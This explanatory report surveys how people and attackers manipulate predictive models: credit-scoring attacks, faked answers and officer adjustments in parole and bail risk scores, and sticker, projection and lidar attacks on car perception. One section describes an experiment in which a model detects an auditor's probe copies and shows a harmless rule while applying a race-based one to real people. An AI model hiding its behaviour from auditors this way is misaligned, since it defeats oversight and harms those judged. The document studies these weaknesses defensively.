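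Temporary gaming of credit scores does not fit the pattern of the model's errors either. Rajan and colleagues used a second set of loan records that tracked scores after borrowers got their mortgages. A score inflated for the application should have fallen soon afterwards. Such falls were more common among borrowers with high scores, while the model's errors were concentrated among those with low ones. The effect of false income statements is harder to separate from that of lenders' incentives, because borrowers can safely exaggerate their income only when the lender doesn't check.

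Rajan and colleagues had no figures for how many loans each lender sold, so they inferred the cause from trends across the whole market. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, challenge their explanation with records of mortgages made from 2004 to 2016, including ones that lenders kept. They tested logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Both could be very inaccurate on loans from years other than those they were fitted to, including years after 2008, when the private securitisation market had almost disappeared. They argue that this is because the features on an application have no stable relationship with the later events that trigger default. Fitting the models to a mixture of good and bad years generally made the logistic regression more stable but did little for the random forest.

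So a default model can fail without securitisation. But a general change in the economy doesn't easily explain why poorly documented loans went wrong more often than fully documented ones in much the same postcodes, or why interest rates converged most at low credit scores. Lenders' incentives convincingly explain part of the failure before 2008, though probably not all of it. Rajan and colleagues call the failure an example of the Lucas critique, because lenders changed their behaviour once investors relied on the score. In effect, lenders gamed the investors' models by making loans that looked good on the reported figures.

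### Computed attacks on Lending Club loans

None of these people needed to know a model's weights. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues at the University of Twente in the Netherlands tested what an attacker who did know the weights could achieve. They used about 396,000 past loans from Lending Club, an American online marketplace that matched borrowers with investors. They fitted a logistic regression, a neural network and a *transformer*, a type of network that learns which features to consider together.

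The data had 28 features, but the gradient attacks could change only annual income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance and card utilisation. The researchers scaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 and allowed the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent to move it by 0.1. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, had no such limit. A fourth test used random noise, which pushed some features to their minimum or maximum and could also swap the loan's purpose or the borrower's postcode.

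Changing a feature by a tenth of its range could be a very large lie. Before the researchers removed implausible values, incomes ran from zero to $8.7 million, with an average of about $74,000. The paper doesn't give the cut-off for income, so readers can't convert a tenth of the range into dollars. The attacks also change income and the debt-to-income ratio separately, as if they were unrelated. The study treats card balances as self-reported, although lenders normally get them from credit-reporting agencies.

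Niewzwaag and colleagues mainly measured the *area under the ROC curve*. For a credit model, this is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen repaid loan a better score than a randomly chosen default. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Both gradient attacks reduced the logistic regression's area by the same amount, from 0.904 to 0.862, because extra steps gain nothing against a linear model.

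Alongside that seemingly modest fall, the share of defaults that the model caught dropped from 75.8% to 65.0%. In a test set of about 62,600 loans, it therefore approved roughly 1,330 more that went bad. The table shows the share of defaults that each model caught after ordinary training and after adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method.

| Model and training | Unaltered data | Fast gradient sign method | DeepFool |
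|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 75.8% | 65.0% | 56.2% |
| Logistic regression, adversarial | 71.0% | 86.8% | 74.5% |
| Neural network, ordinary | 77.3% | 69.8% | 75.1% |
| Neural network, adversarial | 68.4% | 84.7% | 62.9% |
| Transformer, ordinary | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% |
| Transformer, adversarial | 68.4% | 94.4% | 64.6% |

The worst result for an ordinary model came when the DeepFool attack reduced the share of defaults the transformer caught from 75.9% to 50.5%. The lower figure may be unstable, because the transformer still caught 60.2% in a second set of results, which averages over several ways of splitting the data. The logistic regression's result against the fast gradient sign method barely changed between the two sets.

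The researchers repeated the study on a smaller set of loans from Prosper, another online marketplace. There the models were much less accurate even before any attack, with areas of about 0.70, and the attacks did more damage to the neural network. Its area fell from 0.698 to 0.588 under the fast gradient sign method and to 0.545, little better than guessing, under DeepFool. This may be because the Lending Club data contained a feature, such as the postcode, that identified defaulters unusually well and that the gradient attacks did not alter. When the fixed features predict default less well, a model has to rely more on the ones that applicants can change.

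### Why the trained models did better under attack

For the adversarial training, Niewzwaag and colleagues mixed 80% ordinary cases with 20% altered ones. The results look too good, because a defaulter who lied was more likely to be refused than one who told the truth. After training, the transformer caught 68.4% of defaults in unaltered data but 94.4% in data altered by the fast gradient sign method, and its area under the ROC curve rose from 0.901 to 0.980. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack changes features by a fixed amount, and that the models learned to recognise this change.

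That was probably so easy because the researchers evidently altered only the defaulters' data, so any sign of alteration was also a sign of default. The ordinary logistic regression correctly approved 83.9% of loans that were later repaid, whether or not the test data had been through a gradient attack or DeepFool. If the attacks had also changed the features of good borrowers, some of those decisions should have changed too. Under the fast gradient sign method, the model also predicted 1,335 fewer defaults than before, which matches the roughly 1,330 defaulters who escaped detection.

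Suppose, as an invented example, that stated income averages 0.2 standard deviations above the mean among people who repay and 0.2 below it among people who default. If every defaulter overstates income by 0.6, their average rises to 0.4 above the mean, higher than that of the people who repay. A model refitted to this data will treat a high stated income as a sign of default. It will do well on a test set in which defaulters tell the same lie, but a defaulter who knew the new weights would claim a lower income instead.

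The logistic regression's results show that the simulated attackers did not adapt in this way. If an attacker uses a linear model's own weights to make defaulters look safer, every altered defaulter gets a better score or the same one, so the model cannot catch more of them than before. Yet the adversarially trained logistic regression caught 71.0% of defaults in unaltered data and 86.8% under attack. The altered test cases must therefore have been computed on a different model, most likely the one with ordinary training. The high scores after adversarial training show resistance to an outdated attack, not how well the models would do against someone who had studied the new weights.

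The training might also work badly if good borrowers changed their features, because a model that has learned to associate such changes with default could refuse them loans. None of the gradient tests would show this, because the good borrowers in them never change their features in response to the score.

After the training, the transformer's accuracy on unaltered data rose from 82.4% to 84.6%, which Niewzwaag and colleagues present as a sign that robustness need not reduce ordinary performance. But the model approved more borrowers overall, including more who defaulted as well as more who repaid. The share of defaults it caught fell by 7.5 percentage points, so it missed about 920 more of them in the test set. Since a default usually costs a lender more than refusing a good loan, the training could reduce profit even though it raised accuracy.

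Training against one attack could also make a model weaker against another. Under DeepFool, the ordinary neural network caught 75.1% of defaults, while the version trained against the fast gradient sign method caught 62.9%. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend training on a mixture of attacks, which gave the two networks more even results. Mixed training is a reasonable precaution, but its best scores have the same flaw. The transformer trained on the mixture caught 95.4% of defaults under the fast gradient sign method, compared with 75.0% in unaltered data.

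### Attacks that may change any feature

The black-box attack of Kazoom and colleagues seems far more dangerous. On a set of credit-card applications, it succeeded at least 95.7% of the time against every model they tested, including 97.4% against logistic regression. In the Twente study, the logistic regression missed about 14% of the defaulters it had previously caught when the gradient attacks were used, and the transformer missed about a third of those it had caught when DeepFool was used.

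Much of this difference may come from what each attack was allowed to change. Kazoom and colleagues require every altered value to stay within its column's range, to be a whole number where necessary and to belong to a valid category. They also mention business rules but don't list any, and they don't name any features that the attack must leave alone because an applicant can't change them or a lender would verify them. If a past default were influential, the attack could change it to zero, a valid value but not one an applicant can enter on a form.

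Kazoom and colleagues cite a file of credit data that the computer scientist Ross Quinlan placed in a public archive. The archive's version replaces the feature names with meaningless symbols to protect the applicants, so nobody can tell from it which columns contain information an applicant could misstate.

On some of the other datasets, an attack may succeed without the model making a mistake, as it would if a loan applicant had actually paid off the debts. In one dataset, the model decides whether X has won a finished game of tic-tac-toe, with the nine squares as features. Changing a square can change who won, so a model that changes its answer may be right both times. In another, the model predicts which way a balance will tip from the weights and their distances from the centre, and changing any of these can change the correct answer.

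Some of the models were also inaccurate before anyone attacked them. When Kazoom and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model, without further training, it was right about only 22.5% of the tic-tac-toe games and 53.3% of the credit applications. A 100% success rate against such a model is weak evidence that the attack is effective. The results for models that had learned the credit task are more informative, because those models were 75% to 82% accurate. Against all of them, the attack used an average of ten rounds, the maximum allowed, and a real applicant is unlikely to get that many tries.

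Neither study attacked a lender's working system or showed that any applicant has ever computed an attack on a credit score. A real lender may compare stated income with tax records, look up card balances itself, limit repeat applications and send unusual cases to a person. Neither set of experiments included any of these checks. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks leave out borrowers' incentives and lenders' verification. Old loan files can't supply either one, because they don't record what an applicant would have been willing to change. Researchers have tested that question directly in a field experiment in Kenya.

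## Parole and bail: who controls the answers that produce a risk score

A loan applicant usually fills in the form that the lender scores. A prisoner or a newly arrested person more often answers questions while an officer records the answers and adds entries from police and court files. A judge or a board then decides whether to follow the score. All of these people can change the result, most of them without knowing the model's weights.

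American authorities use risk scores at three stages, and evidence about one stage may not apply to the others. At a bail hearing, soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial. A parole board decides whether to release a prisoner before the sentence ends. After a release, an officer decides how closely to supervise the person. The table lists the steps for a typical score, from the first interview to the decision.

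| Step | Who can alter the result | What trace the change leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Interview or questionnaire | The person assessed, by hiding or inventing facts | Only the false answer |
| Turning answers into entries | The officer, by deciding what counts as a job or a drug problem | Usually none |
| Criminal record | Police, courts and whoever classifies an offence as violent | A file that others can check |
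| Turning points into a risk level | The agency, by choosing the comparison group and the cut-offs | A setting or a written policy |
| Recommendation | The officer, by overriding the score | A written reason, where the rules require one |
| Decision | The judge or board, unless the law ties them to the score | The decision itself |

### Checks for false and careless answers

COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment that New York's parole board uses, draws on criminal history and a questionnaire about work, drugs, friends and attitudes. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, describes two checks on the answers in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012). One, the *lie scale*, includes questions about feeling unhappy or angry. Hardly anyone can truthfully answer "never", so a pattern of such answers alerts the officer that the person may be lying or not paying attention.

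The *random-responding test* uses 37 pairs of items that people usually answer in similar ways. Someone who ticks boxes without reading will often give answers that don't match. Northpointe set the limit to flag the least consistent 5% of respondents. A limit set this way flags 5% of the group used to set it, however many of them answered at random. If only 1% of that group answered at random, at least four-fifths of the people flagged had answered sincerely. If 20% did, the test missed at least three-quarters of the random responders.

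Checks of this kind can also disagree with one another. *The Inconsistency of Inconsistency Scales* (Nikolova, Hendry and colleagues, 2012) compared the consistency checks in two personality questionnaires taken by 1,741 American prisoners and people in court-ordered drug treatment. One check flagged 3% of the usable questionnaires and the other flagged 16%. People took the two questionnaires in separate sessions, so some may have been less careful in the second. But the gap is large enough that a flag may depend as much on the choice of test as on the person taking it.

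Neither COMPAS check can catch a plausible lie. A man who admits to getting angry sometimes, answers the paired items consistently and claims to still have a job he lost last month will pass both. The checks may instead flag people who read badly, and Nikolova and colleagues point out that offenders typically read much worse than the general population. That could harm them, because the guide lists concerns about either check as a reason for an officer to raise someone's supervision level above the software's recommendation.

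The agency also has some control over the result, because it chooses the comparison group against which COMPAS ranks each person from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 usually count as low risk and 8 to 10 as high. Someone whose answers are ordinary among prisoners may look risky next to people on probation, so changing the group can change a person's label even when their answers and record stay the same.

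### Whether faking spoils the prediction

Offenders can make themselves look better on some questionnaires. Kelsey, Rogers and Robinson (2015), in *Self-Report Measures of Psychopathy*, found that jail detainees with moderate and high levels of psychopathy could, overall, create a good impression on three questionnaires that measure it. Robinson and Rogers (2015), in *Empathy Faking in Psychopathic Offenders*, studied faked empathy among 81 male detainees, and Gillard and Rogers (2015), in *Denial of risk*, studied the effect of such faking on risk assessments. The psychopathy experiment is good evidence that detainees can fake their answers, but it doesn't show how many people do so when they apply for parole, and it tested psychopathy questionnaires rather than reoffending scores.

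Loza, Loza Fanous and Heseltine (2007), however, concluded in *The myth of offenders' deception on self-report measure predicting recidivism* that the Self-Appraisal Questionnaire, which does predict reoffending, is not vulnerable to lying. They based this on two comparisons. The first was between 429 offenders who completed the questionnaire for research and 75 who completed it while seeking early release. In the second, 106 people completed it twice, once after being told that the answers were for research and once after being told that the answers would affect release.

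The 75 people seeking early release may have been less risky to begin with or more guarded, and comparing them with volunteers can't separate the two. The second comparison avoids this problem by using the same people twice, but they may not have believed that a researcher's questionnaire would affect their release.

Other studies looked at what happened after release. *The Self-appraisal Questionnaire* reports that, in a five-year follow-up of 91 Canadian prisoners, the questionnaire predicted outcomes at least as well as four assessments that clinicians carried out. The 124 men in *Predictive Validity Despite Social Desirability* (Mills, Loza and Kroner, 2003) were undergoing psychological assessments for release decisions, so they had a real reason to look good. The Government of Canada's *Do offenders lie* lists this among several studies in which risk measures predicted about equally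 well for people who tended to give flattering answers and people who didn't. It also reports that more antisocial offenders were less likely to manage their image.

However, Hildebrand, Wibbelink and Verschuere (2018), in *Do impression management and self-deception distort self-report measures*, describe earlier findings with offenders as mixed. Loza also co-wrote several of the studies that support the questionnaire, so results from independent researchers would be more persuasive.

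A questionnaire can keep predicting well even when people successfully fake their answers. Suppose that 100 prisoners have honest scores spread evenly from 1 to 20, and that a parole board will consider anyone who scores 10 or less, so 50 people qualify. If everyone shades their answers enough to lower their scores by 3 points, the order stays the same, and the score separates those who will reoffend from those who won't exactly as well as before. But 65 people now qualify. If only five people fake their answers, the order hardly changes, so a study of predictive accuracy would probably not detect them, though each may get a hearing they would have been denied had they answered honestly.

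The Canadian studies are reassuring about ranking people but provide much less evidence about using a fixed cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from 10 to 7 would restore the original fifty, but it would penalise anyone who answered honestly, just as raising a loan threshold would.

### What officers enter at the bail stage

The best evidence about officers comes from bail. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) visited eight jurisdictions and interviewed 74 people who work with pretrial risk scores or defendants. She spoke to 26 supervisors and analysts across 11 states, then concentrated on Virginia, where every pretrial agency uses the same instrument. An officer there normally interviews the defendant in jail and enters the risk factors. The instrument converts these into points and then a risk level, and a grid combines that level with the type of charge to recommend release or detention.

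Officers who use the same instrument and state manual still interpret the same item differently. One told Riley that a defendant counted as employed with 20 hours of work a week, whether or not the earnings were taxed. A colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and said that odd jobs didn't count. A defendant who does 25 hours a week of casual building work would therefore count as employed with the first officer but not with the second.

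The item on past drug abuse is also open to interpretation. The state manual gives examples such as repeated use, drug convictions and earlier treatment, but doesn't specify how far back an officer should look. One officer relied on convictions, counselling and failed tests. Another, in a different jurisdiction, relied on conversation and remarked that "a while" might mean two or three years to an officer but three days to an addict.

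These differences can arise without anyone wanting to change the outcome. But one officer described deliberately changing the employment and drug entries for defendants near the cutoff for a release recommendation, to see whether the recommendation changed. Usually it didn't. When it did, the officer sometimes kept the favourable version if it seemed legitimate. An outside attacker would like to run the same trial-and-error search, but the officer already had the access, the true facts and as many attempts as necessary.

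The people who control access to the interview can also affect the outcome. Some pretrial officers suspected that jail staff, to avoid escorting defendants, reported refusals by people they had never properly asked. A public defender said that courts hold a missing score against a client when a note describes the person as uncooperative, so a defendant could be penalized without having been properly asked for an interview.

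Some tools, including the Public Safety Assessment, use records instead of an interview, but their inputs still depend on human judgement. One input to the Public Safety Assessment is whether the defendant has a previous violent conviction, so someone has to decide which local offences are violent. In one state, a manager told Riley that some counties received finished scores while others received raw data and worked out the scores themselves, with little guidance.

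### Recorded and unrecorded changes

Officers in Virginia may openly disagree with the instrument by entering their own recommendation in the state's case system and writing a short justification for the court. The state tells them not to do this in more than 15% of cases. Some instead leave the official recommendation in place and add remarks about the defendant's circumstances, which can influence a judge without counting towards the limit.

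Riley classifies changes by whether a rule governs them, whether they leave a record, who can see them and whether they break an explicit rule. The record matters most for checking later whether the officers were right. Two officers, for example, might each want to release a defendant who scores one point above the limit. The first records an override, so the judge sees both the high score and the reason for ignoring it, and an analyst can later check how often people released in this way returned to court. The second lowers the score by marking the defendant as employed, so the judge and the analyst see an ordinary low score for an employed defendant, with no sign that the officer changed anything.

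The second change can also distort the next version of the model. If officers tend to mark people as employed when they trust them for other reasons, and those people do return to court, employment will look in the records like a better predictor of returning than it is. Developers who refit the score would then give employment more weight, and officers who alter that entry would have more influence over the result.

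Officers don't always intervene in the defendant's favour. Some recommended detention for people with addictions because they feared an overdose, which the instrument doesn't count because it predicts missed court dates and new arrests. Others recommended against release in rape or child abuse cases because they feared public blame. One preferred to leave the risky decision to the judge, saying "let the judge override me". Even without a personal interest in the defendant's freedom, these officers cared how a mistake would look.

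Kentucky limits such choices by calculating scores in state-run call centres, using a tool that needs no interview. But its pretrial officers still write reports on defendants' finances, drug use and past conduct, which they can use to persuade a judge. Tighter control of scoring may therefore move discretion to a later step. Riley also sees some value in discretion, because an officer may recognise a kind of case that was rare in the data used to build the tool.

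Interviews like these show how and why people alter scores, but not how often. The officer who tested different entries may be one of very few or one of many. Because these changes are unrecorded, they are hard to count and to supervise.

### What happened when officers overrode a supervision score

Recorded overrides are easier to study. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) examined 259,571 people under federal supervision after a conviction. Officers were deciding how intensively to supervise people in the community, not whether to release them. They scored 15 risk factors, and the total, from 0 to 18, placed each person in one of four levels. Officers could then choose a different level if a supervisor approved.

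Officers overrode the risk level of 27,480 people, or 10.6%. About 99% of these changes raised the level. Nearly half followed a policy that allowed officers to move people convicted of sex offences to a higher level, and 93% of those people ended up in the highest. The table compares how many of the people whose level officers changed were rearrested within two years, grouped by their original level and then by the level the officer chose.

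| Risk level | Rearrest rate, by original level | Rearrest rate, by officer's level | People originally at this level | People at this level after override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% | 9.7% | 12,766 | 175 |
| Low to moderate | 18.7% | 7.5% | 9,452 | 5,503 |
| Moderate | 27.9% | 16.9% | 5,229 | 4,801 |
| High | 18.2% | 16.9% | 33 | 17,001 |

Before the overrides, people at the moderate level were four times as likely to be rearrested as people at the low level. Afterwards, the moderate and high levels had the same rearrest rate. The area under the ROC curve, which here measures how well the levels ranked people by risk of rearrest, fell from 0.67 to 0.56. For the sex-offence overrides it fell to 0.51, almost the same as guessing, because nearly everyone received the same label. Overrides at the officer's own discretion lowered it much less, from 0.67 to 0.63.

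These figures cover only the overridden tenth of the sample, so the effect on the whole system's accuracy would be smaller. The outcome measured was any new arrest, excluding arrests for technical violations. An officer who moved a sex offender up a level may have been worried about a rarer and more serious crime. Other arrests dominate that measure, so it would barely reflect such crimes. The discretionary changes are a fairer test of individual judgement. Officers' most common reason for these changes was substance abuse, which was already included in the score.

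A lower rearrest rate at the high level might also mean that closer supervision worked. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both groupings. But both groupings contain the same 27,480 people with the same outcomes, so the overall rate would be the same whether or not supervision had worked. Testing the explanation would require comparing similar people who received different supervision.

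In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied people released on parole in Georgia from 2013 to 2015, focusing on 8,352 whose scores were near a boundary between supervision levels. Parole officers differ in how readily they depart from the score. Because they were assigned at random, a difference in later arrests is more likely to come from the officer's decision than from the parolee's character. Moving people to stricter supervision reduced rearrests, while moving them to lighter supervision had no significant effect.

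The Georgia study is a working paper, and Powell works for the department it examines, so its findings need confirmation, but it changes how to read the federal result. If closer supervision lowers a person's chance of rearrest from 30% to 15%, the officer's "high risk" label will look like an error in the data even though the supervision halved the risk. An override can make the risk levels less accurate as forecasts and still be a good decision. The federal figures show that accuracy fell, but not that the extra supervision was wasted.

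### Louisiana's score, which prisoners can't improve

Louisiana's parole board, unlike Virginia's judges, can't ignore a bad risk score. Since August 2024, a moderate or high rating from the state's TIGER tool has barred most existing prisoners from a hearing. Seven criminal justice experts consulted by ProPublica said no other state uses risk scores to automatically rule out large parts of its prison population.

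The state corrections department and Louisiana State University developed TIGER with a $1.75 million federal grant to decide who needed classes, therapy or job training. Officials began using it in parole decisions in 2018, when the board could still weigh it against other evidence. Most of the items concern the person's past, including offences, work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole revocations. Breaking parole on a 1994 drug conviction, by drinking and staying out after curfew, still counted three decades later against Calvin Alexander, the 70-year-old whose hearing the state cancelled.

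Work history is the only one of those items that a prisoner could easily misstate, and only if it comes from an interview. Because a hearing now depends on the rating, staff who enter borderline answers have more power than they had when the score was advisory. ProPublica doesn't report that anyone in Louisiana has altered an entry, and the Virginia interviews show only that officers there have done so.

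Before the law changed, a prisoner with a poor rating could still persuade the board that he had reformed. Alonzo Allen had the same rating as Alexander and a similar criminal history, but his hearing was in 2021. The prison's warden praised Allen's work on his addiction and said he had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. Under the current rule, the board would not have heard this. It voted unanimously to release him, and nearly four years later he had a steady job and had not broken his parole. One success can't show that the rating was wrong, since many people at moderate risk never reoffend.

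Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the law, argued that hopeless applications were delaying prisoners who deserved release, and that a risk score would make the system more efficient. Governor Jeff Landry said that early release insulted victims and that the state's programmes failed to rehabilitate people. The chair of the parole board said that Landry's reforms would improve public safety. A state may reasonably want a consistent rule that a prisoner can't avoid by being persuasive. But the board's caseload had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023, which weakens the efficiency argument.

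The number of people paroled fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect. Between August and mid-December 2024, at least 70 hearings were cancelled because of risk scores. The score can't explain the whole fall, because the same law required a unanimous vote and a longer clean disciplinary record. Several legal scholars told ProPublica that applying the rule to people already in prison might violate the constitutional ban on retroactively increasing a punishment. Sonja Starr of the University of Chicago based this argument partly on the fact that good behaviour can't lower the score.

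### Outcomes that only a release can reveal

Denying people release also makes it harder to check whether their scores were right. A developer can record whether a released prisoner was arrested within three years, but nobody can observe what someone still in prison would have done outside. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. It is similar to that of the lender whose records omit the applicants it turned away after an interview.

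A parole board may likewise refuse a man who makes threats during his interview, but a model fitted to data on released prisoners will give him the same low score as calmer men with identical records. The error could also run the other way if boards refuse people for reasons that make them look bad but are unrelated to their risk.

Researchers studying bail can sometimes test a model by using differences in how lenient judges are. They fit the model to defendants whom strict judges released, then test it on the larger group whom lenient judges released. But even the most lenient judge releases only some people. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, point out that if the most lenient parole official released 40% of applicants, the method could not directly test the model on the other 60%.

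They instead used people who had left New York's prisons without the board's approval. Their model used 91 pieces of information, mostly from criminal and prison records, to predict any arrest and any arrest for a violent felony within three years. They fitted it to 4,168 men whom the board released between 2012 and 2015. They then applied it to 6,784 men whom the board had refused in the same period but who left prison after their sentences expired. The model's predictions for these men were accurate for arrests overall and slightly too low for violent felony arrests.

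That small error would be expected if the board had noticed some signs of danger that weren't in the records. A second test looked at people released in 2017, when the board released 31% of applicants, compared with an average of 20% in the earlier years. This group therefore probably included people whom the board would previously have refused. Over one year, the model predicted violent arrests accurately for the group but slightly underestimated other arrests. Neither test suggests that the model was badly wrong about people whom the board would normally keep in prison.

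The refused men in the test do not represent everyone the board refused. They had to have finished their sentences by early 2016, which excludes anyone serving a maximum of life. They were also older when they left prison than at their hearings, and may have completed more programmes. To allow for such errors, Laqueur and Copus repeated their calculations assuming that refused prisoners were twice as risky as predicted. They still estimated that the board could have released more than twice as many people without raising the arrest rate. Releasing more people at the same arrest rate would still mean more arrests in total during those years, although most of these men would eventually have left prison anyway.

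New York's parole board had a risk score, COMPAS, but often gave other reasons for refusing parole. The Vera Institute's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* found that commissioners cited only the original crime in 60% of the refusals in its sample. Their judgements about public safety often contradicted the score. Someone who lowered their score by giving false answers might therefore gain nothing. In Louisiana, prisoners need a low rating to get a parole hearing at all, so false answers could determine whether they get one.

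Louisiana could run a similar test on prisoners whom the law now bars from parole, once they have served their full sentences. The results would come too late for Alexander, who had about five years left on his sentence when ProPublica wrote about him, and they would describe people who were older at release than when their scores made them ineligible. Until then, the state will learn mostly about prisoners whom TIGER rated low-risk, so it may discover that some of them were dangerous but not that some of the prisoners barred from parole were safe to release.

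### A model that deceives its auditor

The prisoners, defendants and officers in these studies gave a flattering answer, chose a convenient definition or set the score aside. None of them computed an attack from a model's weights. Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated a computed deception with criminal justice data in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), but in their experiment the model's owner deceived an auditor who was trying to find out how the model worked.

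LIME and SHAP estimate which features mattered to a model's decision about one person. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of that person's record, submits them to the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the answers. If changing the number of past convictions often changes the answer, that feature gets a large weight. An auditor doesn't need access to the model's internals, which is useful when a company keeps them secret.

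The altered copies often look unlike any real record. One might combine an age of 19 with 25 previous convictions, or change an entry without changing others that depend on it. Slack and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell such copies from genuine records, and used it as a switch:

- If a record looked genuine, the system applied a rule based on race.
- If it looked like one of the auditor's altered copies, the system applied a harmless rule based on an unrelated feature.

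The researchers built this system with the records of Florida defendants who had received COMPAS scores. The explanation tools generally identified the unrelated feature as the important one, even though race decided the outcome for real people. Because the researchers wrote the discriminatory rule themselves to test the tools, their experiment is evidence of the tools' weakness, not of how COMPAS reaches its scores.

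The switch works only while it can detect an audit. An auditor who submits genuine past records and compares the results by race will trigger the same rule that was applied to defendants, and in this case the pattern would be obvious. Changing only the race on a genuine record may also reveal the rule, if the rest of the record still looks normal. Both tests require access to realistic records and to the system the agency actually uses, since an owner who knows which copy the auditor will examine can supply a different model.

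## Driving: altered signs, projected images and false sensor signals

Lending and parole models get information about people from forms, interviews or records. A car's sensors take in whatever is in front of them, so a stranger beside the road can supply a false input without touching the car. An attack that fools the network reading a sign may still have no effect on the car, because the sensors capture the sign many times as the car approaches, and several programs process the data between the sensors and the brakes. Any of these programs can correct or discard an error.

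### From the sensors to the brakes

Automated cars commonly use cameras, radar and lidar. Cameras record colour and text. Radar sends out radio waves and uses the echoes to measure distance and speed. *Lidar*, short for light detection and ranging, sends out laser pulses in many directions and times each reflection:

distance = speed of light × return time ÷ 2.

An echo from a vehicle 20 metres ahead returns after about 133 billionths of a second. Each echo gives the position of one point, and together the points form a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings, called a *point cloud*.

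*SoK*, a 2025 survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks (not the survey of attackers' knowledge with the same short title), describes how a typical system gets from these signals to a driving action:

1. Detection software finds and labels objects in the camera images and point clouds.
2. Sensor fusion combines the results from different sensors.
3. Tracking links the detections of one object over time.
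4. Prediction estimates where each tracked object is going.
5. Planning decides whether to brake, steer or carry on, using an estimate of the car's own position.
6. Control carries out the plan through the brakes, steering and motor.

The order of these steps varies, and some newer systems replace most of them with a single network. The table shows where each kind of attack enters the system and what else has to happen before the car reacts.

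| What the attacker changes | Where the first error appears | What must happen next |
|---|---|---|
| The surface of a sign, or a poster near the road | Detection in camera images | The error must last long enough for the system to act on it |
| Markings on the road | Lane detection | Steering must follow the false lane |
| Light projected onto a road or wall | Detection in camera images | Fusion must accept an object that radar and lidar do not register |
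| Laser pulses that reach the lidar | The point cloud, before detection | A fake object must survive fusion and tracking, or a hidden one must escape the other sensors |
| Laser pulses that distort many lidar points | The estimate of the car's own position | Planning must rely on that estimate |
| Written words in the scene | A model that interprets text and images together | The model must treat the words as relevant to its driving |

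An attacker who wants a car to brake for a vehicle that doesn't exist could fake one right in front of it, but *SoK* reports that faking an object within five metres remains difficult against modern lidar. A fake vehicle farther away may work better if it seems to be moving into the car's path, because the prediction software may forecast a collision and the planner may brake hard. But the attacker must keep the fake vehicle moving convincingly through many successive frames. The survey notes that fooling one component does not guarantee that the system as a whole will cause harm.

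### The early demonstrations

Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues developed the best-known sign attack, which they released in 2017 and published in 2018. Their stickers made software read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit, as Schneier (2017) reported in *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs*. SC Media's *Subtle manipulation of street signs can fool self-driving cars, researchers report* gives a success rate of 100% for small stickers that looked like street art and about 67% for stickers that looked like graffiti. The researchers attacked research classifiers that did not control a car, although the SC Media article says they "fooled the vehicles".

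Eykholt and colleagues changed only the sign itself and computed the changes to work across many views. Sceptics had already objected that a car sees a sign from many distances and angles, so a pattern that works in one photograph should fail in most others. An article held by the AI Incident Database makes this objection and adds that many earlier attacks also altered the background, which nobody can do on a real road. Eykholt and colleagues' results show that some patterns still work when the viewpoint changes, but not what a car would do if a pattern fooled it in only some images.

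In 2019 researchers at Tencent Keen Security Lab, a Chinese security research group, put small stickers on a road surface. A Tesla's lane-keeping software treated them as a lane marking and steered the car towards the oncoming lane. A year later, Ben Nassi and colleagues used projected images, which leave nothing behind once the projector is off. A Tesla slowed for a projected figure of a person, and a driver-assistance camera made by Mobileye recognised projected speed-limit signs.

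Some changes that fool commercial cameras are simple. CybersecAsia describes a test in which researchers put four computed stickers on a speed-limit sign and removed them one at a time to see when a Mobileye camera would read it correctly. The camera still misread the sign when only a two-inch strip of black tape remained, extending the middle of the "3". Many people who saw the sign didn't notice the change, which a vandal could copy without any calculation.

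### Sign-hiding attacks on four commercial cars

These demonstrations each involved one or two products, so they couldn't show how many cars on the road were vulnerable. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, using four borrowed or rented cars from model years 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four came from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

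Wang and colleagues tested three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector: those of Eykholt and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022). They chose these methods because each had already worked on models other than the one used to compute the attack. None of the three groups had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. They computed each attack on two publicly available detectors, printed the patterns, and put them on stop signs and 25 mph signs.

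The tests took place on sunny afternoons on the roof of a parking structure. A driver approached each sign from about 50 metres away at 5 mph, the speed limit there, and repeated the approach three times. The attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit just as it passed the sign. The test for speed limits was later because these cars don't show a new limit until it applies. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

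Not every car recognised both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. The attack never worked in 28 of them and worked in all three runs in the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% when attacks designed for one model were tested on another.

| Car and sign | Did the car remember a sign it could no longer see? | Attacks that worked |
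|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, 25 mph sign | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, 25 mph sign | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, 25 mph sign | Yes | 0 of 6 |

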